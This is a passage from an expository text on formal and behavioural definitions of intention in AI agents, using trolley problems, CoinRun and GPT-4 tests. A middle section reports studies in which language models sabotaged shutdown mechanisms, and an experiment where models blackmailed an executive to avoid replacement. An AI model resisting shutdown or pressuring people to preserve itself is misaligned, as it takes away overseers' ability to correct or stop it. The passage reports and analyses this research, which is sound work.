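2. Choose a set of variables, and for each variable choose the settings in which to hold it fixed.
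3. In those settings, give each variable the value it would have under π. In all other settings, let it vary as usual.
4. Check whether π̂ has become at least as good as π:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with the chosen variables held as under π in the chosen settings)

5. Check that no smaller set of variables or settings would have been enough.

If the choice passes both checks, the agent intentionally causes the outcomes of those variables in those settings. The surgeon's choice has two settings, one where the operation would succeed and one where it would fail. If we guarantee the cure only in the setting where the operation would succeed, not operating is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 2. That setting is enough, so the definition leaves out the one where the patient dies. The surgeon therefore intentionally causes the cure if the operation works, but not the death if it fails.

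### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues use a content recommender to show where their definition and Halpern's differ. The recommender chooses content to maximise how much a user watches. The user prefers either comedy or drama, and the recommender has this information. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content that the user will watch whatever their preference. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which gives the recommender a high reward whatever it shows.

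Suppose the user is asleep 20% of the time, a night of uninterrupted playing is worth 3, and a user watching while awake is worth 1. The recommender always shows addictive content, and we compare this with always showing the genre the user doesn't like.

| Setting | Probability | Value of addictive content | Value of the disliked genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, prefers comedy | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Awake, prefers drama | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
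| Asleep with the app on | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected utility | | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Both definitions imply that the recommender acts to affect what the user does, since guaranteeing this effect would raise the disliked genre's value to 1.4. The 2018 definition then depends on the best value that the policy could lead to. A sleeping user is worth 3 and an awake viewer 1, so by this definition the recommender intends the user to sleep with the app on and doesn't intend the user to watch while awake. This is backwards, because nothing the recommender shows affects whether the user falls asleep.

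The 2024 definition gets this right. Guaranteeing the user's behaviour in both awake settings raises the disliked genre's value to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Guaranteeing it in only one raises the value to 1.0, which isn't enough, and adding the sleeping setting changes nothing because the user would be asleep anyway. The recommender therefore intends awake users to watch but doesn't intend anyone to sleep. The definitions disagree because sleep is the most valuable outcome. If sleep were worth only 0.5, the 2018 definition would also pick awake viewing.

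Neither definition explains why the recommender shows addictive content rather than the genre the user likes. Showing the preferred genre is also worth 1.4, so neither option has a higher value.

Considering settings separately also helps with Halpern's ticket buyer. Suppose the chance of the jackpot adds 0.6 to the ticket's expected utility, the chance of the second prize adds 0.5, and the price subtracts 1. Buying is then worth 0.1. If the buyer were going to receive either prize anyway in the settings where the ticket would win it, not buying would be worth at least 0.5. The buyer therefore intends to win either prize, whereas under the 2018 definition the buyer intends only to win the jackpot.

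But requiring the set of settings to be minimal can exclude too much. On the side track, throwing the switch is worth 3.9 to the rescuer. Suppose it rains one day in ten and the rain doesn't affect the trolley or the people. If the five were safe on dry days only, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is more than 3.9. Dry days are therefore enough, and no minimal set includes rainy days. Taken literally, the definition implies that a rescuer who throws the switch in the rain does not intentionally save the five.

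On the loop, the same rescuer does intentionally hit the man in the rain. Guaranteeing the collision on dry days alone is worth only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the rainy days are needed too. This can't be what anyone means by intention. A simple repair is to hold an outcome fixed in every setting where the choice of policy changes it, and to drop only the settings where that choice makes no difference. The verdicts on the surgeon and the recommender stay the same, and the verdict on the rescuer no longer depends on the rain.

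### Intending only what one can affect

The sleeping user illustrates a general theorem. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. So an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where the outcome would be the same whatever policy it followed. The proof relies on minimality. If the alternative policy leads to the same outcome in a setting, holding the outcome fixed there changes nothing, so that setting can't belong to a minimal set.

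The theorem is about the agent's beliefs, so someone who presses a disconnected button at a pedestrian crossing can still intend to change the lights if they believe it works. But believing that an action will cause an outcome doesn't imply intending that outcome. In the side-track case, the rescuer knows that throwing the switch will cause the man's death but doesn't intend it.

This is also the reason for half of the path criterion for intention. The agent can affect the outcome only if a path of arrows runs from the decision to the outcome, and it has a reason to do so only if a path runs from the outcome to a utility.

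Researchers had already found the same criterion while studying incentives. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues revised an earlier definition of an incentive that included things an agent would like to control but couldn't. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move would achieve this. Their definition includes only what the agent can influence through its decision. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive for a variable if its expected utility would change when that variable responded as if the agent had made a different decision, while everything the variable doesn't affect stayed the same.

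An instrumental control incentive requires the same path as an intention, but the two are different. On the side track, throwing the switch is worth 3.9. It would be worth 4.9 if the man survived, as he would if the rescuer had left the switch alone. The two values differ, so the rescuer has an instrumental control incentive on the man's death, but the incentive is to prevent it. *Agent Incentives* explains that these incentives leave out side effects such as changes to something that has no influence on the agent's utility. They include side effects that the agent cares about, so they can't separate a regretted death from an intended one.

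The criterion is more useful for ruling intentions out. In another recommender example from *Agent Incentives*, posts change a user's opinions, and those opinions affect which posts the user clicks on. If the system's reward is the number of clicks, a path runs from its decision through the user's opinions to its reward. It might learn to show posts that provoke strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, so that its reward no longer depends on how it has changed the user's opinions. Without that path, the system can't intend to change those opinions, though it may still change them as a side effect.

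### The side-side track

An agent's plan may also depend on its own later actions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues designed the *side-side track* to study this. A trolley is heading for one person on the main track. Throwing a first switch sends it onto a side track toward five people. A second switch, between the first switch and the five, sends it onto an empty track.

Throwing the first switch sends the trolley toward five people instead of one. Considered alone, this looks much worse than doing nothing, but an agent who then throws the second switch will save everyone.

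Suppose that saving the one person is worth 1, the deaths of the five are worth −5 and each throw subtracts 0.1.

| Policy | Who dies | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both switches | The one | 0 |
| Throw only the first | The five | 1 − 5 − 0.1 = −4.1 |
| Throw both | Nobody | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

The best policy is to throw both switches. If we delete the one person from the diagram, the agent has no reason to throw either switch. If we delete the five, throwing only the first is worth 0.9, so the agent has no reason to throw the second. The agent therefore intends both to save the one person and to keep the five safe, and the model predicts the second throw as soon as the first occurs.

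That prediction depends on the agent's values. A rescuer and a murderer who wants as many deaths as possible would both throw the first switch and would act differently only at the second, so the first throw alone doesn't help an observer tell them apart.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to find the first throw permissible if the agent intends to throw the second switch, but not otherwise. They left testing this with participants for later work.

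Plans can also fail. If the second switch jams one time in ten, throwing both is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−4.2) = 0.3, so the agent should still try. If it jams and the five die, the agent, like the surgeon, has caused deaths while trying to prevent one. If the switch jammed more than 16% of the time, leaving both switches alone would be better, and we would need another explanation for why someone who knew this still threw the first.

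### One decision or several

Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to diagrams with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. On the side-side track, one decision node could include every combination of throws, and the definition would apply to the choice of "throw both". They argue that choosing a policy also accounts for commitment, since it settles the agent's future decisions. Halpern says that replacing single actions with strategies would make no difference to his framework.

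When the decisions are combined into one, the definition can give the agent's reasons for the plan as a whole, but not for each throw. It also assumes that the agent will carry out the plan. Suppose the agent sincerely intends to throw both switches, but after throwing the first, it sees an old enemy among the five and decides to let them die. The second intention replaces the first, but a model with one decision can represent only one of them. The same problem arises if the agent forgets the plan, or knows in advance that it may lose its nerve. Cohen and Levesque's logic was more complicated partly because it had to ensure that the agent stayed committed to its plan over time. Ward and colleagues leave diagrams with several decisions to future work.

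Other researchers start with long sequences of actions and measure how reliably an agent moves towards a goal. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, represents a goal as a set of states the agent may reach at any later time. Its *intention quotient* compares the agent's chance of reaching the goal with the lowest and highest chances possible under any policy. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) instead uses recorded behaviour, adding up the probabilities of all the paths from the agent's current state to one where it fulfils a given desire. If an agent has thrown the second switch in nine out of ten recorded cases, its score for saving everyone is 0.9 just after it throws the first.

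These measures can follow a plan through many steps, but they don't identify the agent's reasons. If we enter "the man is hit" as the goal, a rescuer who always throws the switch gets the highest possible score on both the side track and the loop. An observer could use the scores to estimate whether the agent will throw the second switch, but would still need the counterfactual test to work out why.

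## Testing intention by changing the situation and watching again

Each version of the counterfactual test so far has required knowing the agent's utilities, because the observer had to calculate what the agent would do if an outcome no longer depended on its action. An observer who can change the situation can instead guarantee the outcome, let the agent choose again, and watch what it does.

Suppose an agent operates the switch in a simulated trolley problem. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's values has seen it throw the switch once. A rescuer trying to save the five people on the main track would do this, but so would a murderer who only wants the man on the side track dead. The observer then runs the simulation twice more, and the agent knows what has changed each time. In one run a barrier protects the five, and in the other the man on the side track will die whatever the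 agent does.

| What the observer guarantees | The rescuer | The murderer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Throws (3.9 against 0) | Throws (0.9 against 0) |
| The five live | Leaves it (5 against 3.9) | Throws (0.9 against 0) |
| The one dies | Throws (3.9 against −1) | Leaves it (1 against 0.9) |

The observer sees only whether the agent throws the switch, but two extra runs are enough to tell the two agents apart.

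### Behavioural intention

Ward and colleagues turn this procedure into a definition of *behavioural intention*. They represent the agent as a *policy oracle*, a function Γ that takes any change to the environment and returns the policy the agent would follow after that change. The test has four steps:

1. Observe the agent's policy in the unchanged environment M. Call it π = Γ(M).
2. Choose some outcomes, and the settings in which to hold them fixed.
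3. Give those outcomes the values they would have under π, whatever the agent does, and observe its policy again.
4. If the policy has changed, and no smaller set of outcomes or settings would have changed it, the agent behaviourally intends those outcomes in those settings.

Their earlier definition, subjective intention, compares expected utilities at the last step. Here the observer looks for a change in behaviour instead, so the diagram needs no utility nodes. The diagram also represents the environment as it is, whereas the earlier diagrams represented the agent's beliefs about it.

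Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it maximises expected utility after every possible change to the environment. It must also choose π over an alternative only when π is strictly better.

The proof relies on the fact that holding outcomes at the values they have under π doesn't change what π is worth. If π is still strictly better than every alternative, a robustly optimal agent keeps following it. If an alternative has become better, the agent switches. The second condition settles ties in favour of the alternative. Without the small penalty for throwing the switch, for example, guaranteeing the collision on the loop produces a tie, and a rescuer who kept throwing the switch out of habit would seem not to intend the collision.

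The behavioural definition has no reference set, because the agent picks the alternative from whatever is available. For Daniel, the philanthropist, it gives the same result as a reference set containing both alternatives, so only the schools count as intended. To find out why he chose programme 1 rather than nothing, an experimenter would have to remove programme 2. The experimenter still has to decide which comparison matters, but can now test it by changing the agent's options.

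The definition also covers a very broad range of systems. A thermostat turns the heating off if the sun warms the room, so it behaviourally intends a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept this and say the label is more appropriate the better one can model the system as a rational agent.

### The coin, the ambulance and the banana

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to collect a coin. The character normally starts at the left end of the level, and the coin is at the right end. An agent trained only on such levels kept running right when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin did not change its behaviour, so it was not running to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin was in front of it, so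 it intended to get the coin.

Checking every set of outcomes was not feasible even in this small game, so the result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. It could still have been one of several reasons that were sufficient together, as with the three benefits of Alice's gift to charity.

They then tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They changed its situation by adding a sentence to the user's message, and treated its policy as changed if the meaning of its reply changed.

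In the first test, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. That is plausible, but the added detail also suggests that somebody has taken the symptoms seriously, which might itself make aspirin seem like better advice.

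In the second, better-designed test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that a banana was a good choice and gave no hints. If the question mentioned an apple, it still hinted at a banana. The apple result shows that GPT-4 didn't simply change its behaviour whenever the user named a fruit.

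In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys until the user said "monkey", then went back to hinting at bananas. Saying "monkey" was a means to saying "banana", and GPT-4 stopped pursuing it once it had happened.

The third test went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 for an English translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 provided it. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. Because its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, under a literal reading of the definition it translated the text *in order to* teach the user to make explosives.

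Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the text as instructions for C-4 until the user mentioned it, much as Louis didn't recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. Either way, the user's sentence changed GPT-4's beliefs or priorities as well as the outcome. The refusal is also odd for an agent that wanted the user to learn the recipe, since such an agent would have lost its reason to translate the text without gaining a reason to refuse.

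### What a good intervention leaves alone

An intervention to test whether an agent intended an outcome should guarantee that outcome whatever the agent does, and change nothing else that matters to the choice, including the agent's goals and other beliefs. The agent must also believe the guarantee. For example, if it is told that an ambulance is coming but doubts this, it has the same reason as before to tell the user to call one.

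It is hard to know whether a sentence meets these requirements, so the experimenter also needs a *control intervention*, a similar change that concerns an outcome thought to be irrelevant. For the translation, a suitable control would be "These are instructions for C-4, and I don't know how to make it." This mentions the explosive without guaranteeing that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the mention of C-4 would explain the refusal.

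Language models can give different replies to the same prompt, so the experimenter should compare rates over many runs. Suppose an agent takes an action in 80% of ordinary runs, in 15% when the outcome will happen whether or not it acts, and in 75% under the control. The outcome then seems to be a large part of the agent's reason for acting. If the rate also fell to 15% under the control, the experiment would show very little about the agent's reasons.

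A single sentence can have a large effect even if it adds no new information. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies agents choosing moves on a grid. The experimenters interrupted the model's written reasoning at 240 points and added one of three sentences: a claim that the model's second choice was the correct move, a statement supporting its first choice, or a neutral sentence that named no move.

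The main analysis covered 201 cases where the second choice differed from the model's eventual move. The sentence in favour of the second choice always changed the model's preferred move to that choice when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. The only claim in the sentence was that the model had looked at the grid again. The ambulance test lacked a control like the neutral sentence.

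### Why some models resist being shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The models were solving maths problems and had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a notice that running the command again would shut down their machine. The sabotage would look the same whether a model's goal was to keep running or to finish the problems, which shutdown would prevent.

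In *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar environment and varied it to tell these explanations apart. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version and counted how often it went straight on to run the command.

| Version | Ran the command at once |
|---|---|
| The notice comes as a surprise | 7% |
| The user has said to comply with any shutdown notice | 84% |
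| The user has said that this takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| The first instructions again, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

The measure is strict, because in the first version the other 93% of runs include many in which the model tried to save its work or hand in its answers early, which isn't sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

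The last row comes closest to guaranteeing an outcome. When the request comes after the model has finished the task, the resistance disappears. A model that resisted in order to keep running would have as much reason to resist after finishing the task as before. The change wasn't perfectly clean, because it also replaced a surprise in the middle of a task with an ordinary request at the end.

The second and third versions are a different kind of intervention because they change the model's instructions and so, presumably, its goals. They show that clear instructions can override whatever caused the resistance, but they don't identify the cause, as critics noted in the discussion under the post. A model might work out that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task and still obey an explicit order to allow it. Avoiding shutdown would then have been a means of finishing the maths, and that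 explanation fits the last row as well as ambiguous instructions do.

In 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply with the surprise notice, it raised the possibility in its written reasoning that the notice was part of the puzzle. It failed less often in the second version, but raised this possibility in 89% of those failures. An agent that thinks it has to outwit a fake shutdown has a different causal model from the experimenter's, so its behaviour is weak evidence about how it would treat a real shutdown.

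Clearer instructions don't always work either. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before the user writes anything. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves. In both sets of results, wording strongly affected behavior, so one phrasing isn't enough to infer a model's reasons.

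A commenter on the post pointed to an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which guaranteeing an outcome didn't stop the behaviour. Models that faced replacement could blackmail an executive to prevent it. The experimenters gave them no explicit goal and told them that the new model shared their goals exactly. A model that only wanted those goals pursued would have had no reason to prevent the replacement, but most of the models still blackmailed the executive. This looks like evidence that they wanted to preserve themselves, though the guarantee had failed for some of them, which wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the new model's goals.

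A reason is easier to isolate when the scenario is built from separate facts. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes 94 conflicts built this way. In each one, the model can read a mailbox of eight messages that contain the same kinds of fact: a threat to its goal, how a harmful action would protect the goal, what makes the action harmful, the details needed to carry it out, and a harmless alternative. One or two further messages, such as a notice about a fire-alarm test, are unrelated to the conflict. An experimenter could therefore remove only the link between the harmful action and the goal. A model that still took the action would need some other reason for it. As a control, the experimenter could change the fire-alarm message instead.

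Using many scenarios also protects against generalising from one unusual case. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), which studies how features of an environment affect models' behaviour, a result about conflicting goals came largely from a single scenario. In that scenario, a user asked the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the experimenters recorded whether it refused.

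### Scoring a recorded accident

After an accident, investigators may have the program that was driving the car and a record of what happened, but they can't repeat the drive with the pedestrian's fate fixed in advance. Filip Cano Córdoba and colleagues published a method for this situation in 2023, and his thesis *Towards Responsible AI* develops it further. The method models the car and the street as a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state.

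For each recorded moment, a computer calculates three probabilities of reaching an outcome such as a collision. P_max is the probability under the policy most likely to reach it, P_min the probability under the policy least likely to, and P_agent the probability under the program that was driving. These give two scores:

Agency = P_max − P_min

Intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

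Agency measures how much the driving program could affect the outcome at that moment, and the intention quotient measures how much of that influence it used to bring the outcome about. Suppose the probability of hitting the pedestrian is 0.1 under the safest policy, 0.5 under the most dangerous one, and 0.4 under the program's own. Agency is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the quotient is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.75.

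Moments with more agency count for more in the average. If a later moment had an agency of 0.1 and a quotient of 0, the combined quotient for the two moments would be (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = 0.6. Braking too late to make much difference therefore does little to improve a driver's record.

In the thesis's worked example, a car hits a pedestrian near a crossing. A parked truck had blocked the view, and a puddle had made the road slippery. The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when nobody is within 15 metres, since otherwise the standard for careful driving would be a car that doesn't move. A conclusion requires an average agency of at least 0.5. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counts as evidence of intention, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. Cano Córdoba calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary, and expects the people conducting a real inquiry to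 agree on their own beforehand.

For the recorded drive, the quotient was 0.73 but the agency was only 0.18. Even the best driver could have done little on a wet road with a blocked view, so the record was not enough for a conclusion. The method then generates counterfactual scenarios that keep the recorded movements of the car and the pedestrian but change the background, such as the puddle's size and slipperiness, how cautious the pedestrian is, and whether the truck is there. It scores the program again at each moment and adds scenarios five at a time until it can reach a conclusion or hits a limit.

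| Scenarios, including the recorded one | Intention quotient | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

After 21 scenarios, the method found evidence that the car had intended the collision. This was correct, because Cano Córdoba had programmed it to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. He also tested a cautious driver, which ended with a quotient of 0.14, and a reckless one that ignored the pedestrian. The reckless driver's quotient settled at about 0.53, and the method had reached no conclusion after 100 scenarios. The scores can therefore separate three drivers designed to be different, but these tests didn't measure how well the scores would agree with human judgments or work on a program that wasn't written for the test.

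The counterfactual scenarios change the circumstances of the collision but never guarantee it, so a high quotient still can't rule out a regretted side effect. The method also doesn't account for beliefs. The thesis describes a car that misreads 30 speed limit signs as 80, so it speeds only where the limit is low and seems to do so on purpose. Cano Córdoba defends the result because, for other people on the road, the car behaves exactly like one that speeds deliberately.

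### Agents that don't plan

All of these tests check what an agent would do in a different situation, but some agents never consider the consequences of their actions. A *model-free* reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions tend to earn rewards. Once trained, it looks up the action for its current state. It has no model of the world to predict what that action will do.

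*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* argues that a model-free agent can still have intentions. The title refers to a popular division of human thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. People do many things intentionally out of habit, without thinking about them first, so deliberation can't be necessary for intention. The agent has rough equivalents of the parts of Duff's definition. Its reward function takes the place of a desire, and its training made an action more likely because that action had led to reward.

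The paper concedes that "belief" may be too strong a word for this, since the agent can't tell what its action will cause. It concludes that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment it trained in, and that identifying its intentions requires access to that environment.

For the first CoinRun agent, the answer depends on whether we intervene before or after training. If we put the coin in front of the trained agent, it keeps running, so we conclude that it wasn't running for the coin. If we instead restart training and give the agent the coin's reward whatever it does, it has no reason to learn to run right, so we conclude that it runs right for the sake of the coin. Intervening after training is more useful for predicting what the finished agent will do, while intervening before training helps explain how it came to behave that way. An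 experimenter who tests a model-free agent should say when they intervened.

### How much behaviour can reveal about new situations

A test shows what the agent did in the situations the experimenter created. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an observer can conclude about how an agent would behave in situations that haven't been tested. They assume the agent has a causal model of the world, is right about the effects of its decisions in its training environment, and always maximises expected utility. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the results, including the utility.

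Even under these generous assumptions, the agent's next decision may be impossible to predict. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the results, and 40% of patients in the training environment have high blood pressure. Another drug has fixed blood pressure at the high level in the patients the AI will treat next. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen. The success rates follow from the equations in the paper.

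| | A succeeds | B succeeds | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so can't say which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for ruling a decision out. In a case like this one, where treatments either succeed or fail, the observer can rule out A only if

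P(B succeeds and pressure is high) + P(A fails and pressure is high) > 1

with each probability taken from the training patients who received that treatment. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The condition is strict because it assumes the worst about every patient the observer hasn't seen with high blood pressure. With only 40% of patients in that group, the sum could never exceed 0.8, however well B did. More than half of the patients would need to have high blood pressure before any set of results could rule A out.

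Watching the agent in several altered environments narrows the range of models it might have, which is a good reason to run many interventions. But if the agent learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how, past behaviour can't rule out any decision.

The observer in this result also sees the agent's utility, which the observer at the start of this section could not. If the agent instead pursues some internal substitute for that utility, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the observer again cannot use past behaviour to rule out any decision. Knowing that the two are closely correlated makes past behaviour somewhat informative, but not enough to predict the medical AI's choice.

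Bellot and colleagues define an agent as intending to be fair with respect to gender, for example, if its own causal model implies that changing a person's gender would not change the expected utility of a decision. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with this intention, so an observer can never establish from behaviour alone that an agent intends to be unfair. Nor can an observer establish that the agent is even close to fair.

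## Predicting which actions people judge permissible

Psychologists can test a model by asking people what they think an agent intended and whether its act was permissible, then comparing the answers with the model's predictions. They can do this even if an observer can't prove from behaviour alone what the agent intended. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wanted their 2015 model to predict both kinds of judgment, so they added a formula that calculates permissibility from inferred intentions.

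### From intention to permissibility

The formula has two inputs. One is the probability that the agent intended to harm someone, which comes from inverse planning with a prior under which few agents want anyone dead. The other is the number of lives the act saves minus the number it costs. Each input goes through a *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1:

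Intention score = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (P(no harm intended) − 0.7)))

Lives score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (lives saved − lives lost)))

Permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

The result is the predicted probability that a person will call the act permissible. The 0.7 sets the midpoint of the first curve, so a 30% chance that the agent meant harm lowers the intention score to 0.5. The 7 makes that curve steep. The lives curve is much flatter. Saving a net four lives gives a score of 0.77, and saving a net ten gives 0.95.

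Here are two cases with illustrative probabilities of intended harm:

| | Five saved, one killed | One saved, five killed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent intended harm | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Lives saved minus lives lost | 4 | −4 |
| Intention score | 0.802 | 0.109 |
| Lives score | 0.769 | 0.231 |
| Predicted permissibility | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Most of the gap between the predictions of 0.80 and 0.13 comes from intention. If the second agent were as unlikely to have meant harm as the first, the prediction for the second case would rise by 0.55. Giving the second case only the first case's lives score would raise it by 0.11. But the number of lives also has an indirect effect, because turning a trolley away from one person and toward five is evidence that the agent wanted people dead.

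### Eleven versions of the side track

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online and had them read stories in which a man called Hank throws a switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. At least one of the tracks always held a single person, which left 11 combinations. After each story, participants answered three yes-or-no questions:

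- Was it morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch?
- Did he throw it in order to kill the people on the side track?
- Did he throw it in order to not kill the people on the main track?

They also used a slider to indicate whether Hank more likely believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should count.

Participants found throwing the switch more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. They found it less permissible to kill the brother than to kill a stranger, and saving the brother became less permissible as more strangers were killed. In every version, they were more likely to think that Hank had acted to save people than to kill them. They most often suspected him of wanting to kill when throwing the switch saved no lives overall, or when it killed his brother.

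The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers. The model had five fitted parameters, four in the prior over the agent's desires and norms, plus the weight on intention, which was 0.8. A reduced version with three parameters, none of them this weight, still reached 0.95, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues observe that several of the five hardly affected the fit. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the weight must be close to 0.8. The count of five excludes the slopes and midpoint of the logistic curves, which also had to be chosen.

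These correlations measure how well the model fits the answers that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used to set its parameters, not how well it would predict new ones. The answers were also averaged across participants, so a permissibility of 0.5 means that half said yes and half said no. The model can predict that split without explaining why any particular person answered yes or no.

A more serious limitation is that all 11 versions use the side track layout. Nobody's death there helps to save anyone, so an agent who intends a death must want it for its own sake. The experiment therefore tests whether people suspect Hank of wanting someone dead, but not whether they object to using harm as a means, which is what distinguishes the loop from the side track. For the loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings that people judge throwing the switch less permissible there, and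 showed that their account of intention predicts a difference in the same direction. They collected no ratings for the loop or the side-side track that could test the size of the predicted difference.

### Adding good intentions and better alternatives

The 2015 formula gives a strange result for an agent who is merely greedy. Suppose the owner of a train company diverts a trolley away from one man and into five to stop it from destroying expensive equipment. He doesn't want anyone dead, so we might put the probability of intended harm at 0.1. The formula then gives 0.8 × 0.802 + 0.2 × 0.231 = 0.69, which implies that about two-thirds of people would approve.

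Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, replaced the weighted sum with a *noisy-or* model. In a model of this kind, any one fault is enough to make an act impermissible, but the observer is unsure which faults are present. An agent can be at fault by intending harm, by not intending to help, or by causing more harm than necessary. The thesis presents this as three equations, which simplify to one:

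Permissibility = (1 − P(harm intended)) × P(help intended) × 1 / (1 + gap)

The gap is the expected utility of the best available action minus that of the action the agent chose. It applies only to acts that cause harm, so someone who leaves the switch alone is judged only on intentions. If the greedy owner has a 0.1 probability of intending harm, a 0.2 probability of intending to help and a gap of four lives, the result is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If a rescuer saves five at the cost of one, with a 0.95 probability of intending to help and no gap, the result is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86.

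The gap can also depend on what the agent values. For agents who favour loved ones, this version of the model counts a brother as ten strangers. An agent who saves her brother and kills five strangers has done the best she could by her own values, so her gap is 0. Kleiman-Weiner uses the agent's own values if society accepts the norm behind them. If observers think she should have counted everyone equally, the gap is 4, and a prediction of 0.86 falls to 0.17.

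He tested the model in three experiments:

| What varied | Participants | Dilemmas | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers and a brother on a side track; the agent throws the switch or leaves it | 202 | 22 | 0.97 |
| Side-side track whose second switch may be broken | 198 | 16 | 0.96 |
| Valuable equipment on one of the tracks | 245 | 20 new ones | 0.93 |

The side-side experiment tested a prediction that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had left for later work. There was always one person on the main track and either two or five on the side track. The chance that the second switch was broken was 0%, 40%, 90% or 100%. Participants found throwing the first switch less permissible when they expected more people to die. They usually judged leaving it alone more leniently than throwing it, but not when the second switch was sure to work. In that case, an agent who did nothing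 let a man die when everyone could have been saved, and participants judged this very harshly. The model explains the change through intention. Caution is a reason to leave the first switch alone only if the second might fail, so when it can't fail, the most likely remaining explanation is that the agent wanted the man dead.

In the equipment experiment, Hank owned the train company and stood to lose more than $20 million. When he saved one man and the equipment by killing five people, participants thought he had acted to save the equipment. They didn't think he had wanted to save the man or kill the five people. The deaths were a side effect, as the model predicts. Across the whole experiment, though, the equipment had only a subtle effect on whether people found the act permissible.

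The thesis also addresses the objection that the 2015 model was fitted to the same answers it was tested on. Kleiman-Weiner split the data in half 100 times, each time fitting the model to one half and comparing its predictions with the other. The average correlation was 0.94. A rival model that added up features of each story, such as the number of people on each track, reached 0.71 on the held-out halves, even though it had 96 parameters and the noisy-or model had only four.

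This is better evidence than the original fit, but the held-out answers still came from the same three families of trolley story, and none of the 58 dilemmas used the loop. The rival was also fairly weak, since it treated each question separately and couldn't use an answer about intention to help predict one about permissibility. Only about a fifth of the 288 averages in the combined test concerned permissibility, and the rest were about the agent's intentions, values and attitude to risk.

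### How much it matters that harm is a means

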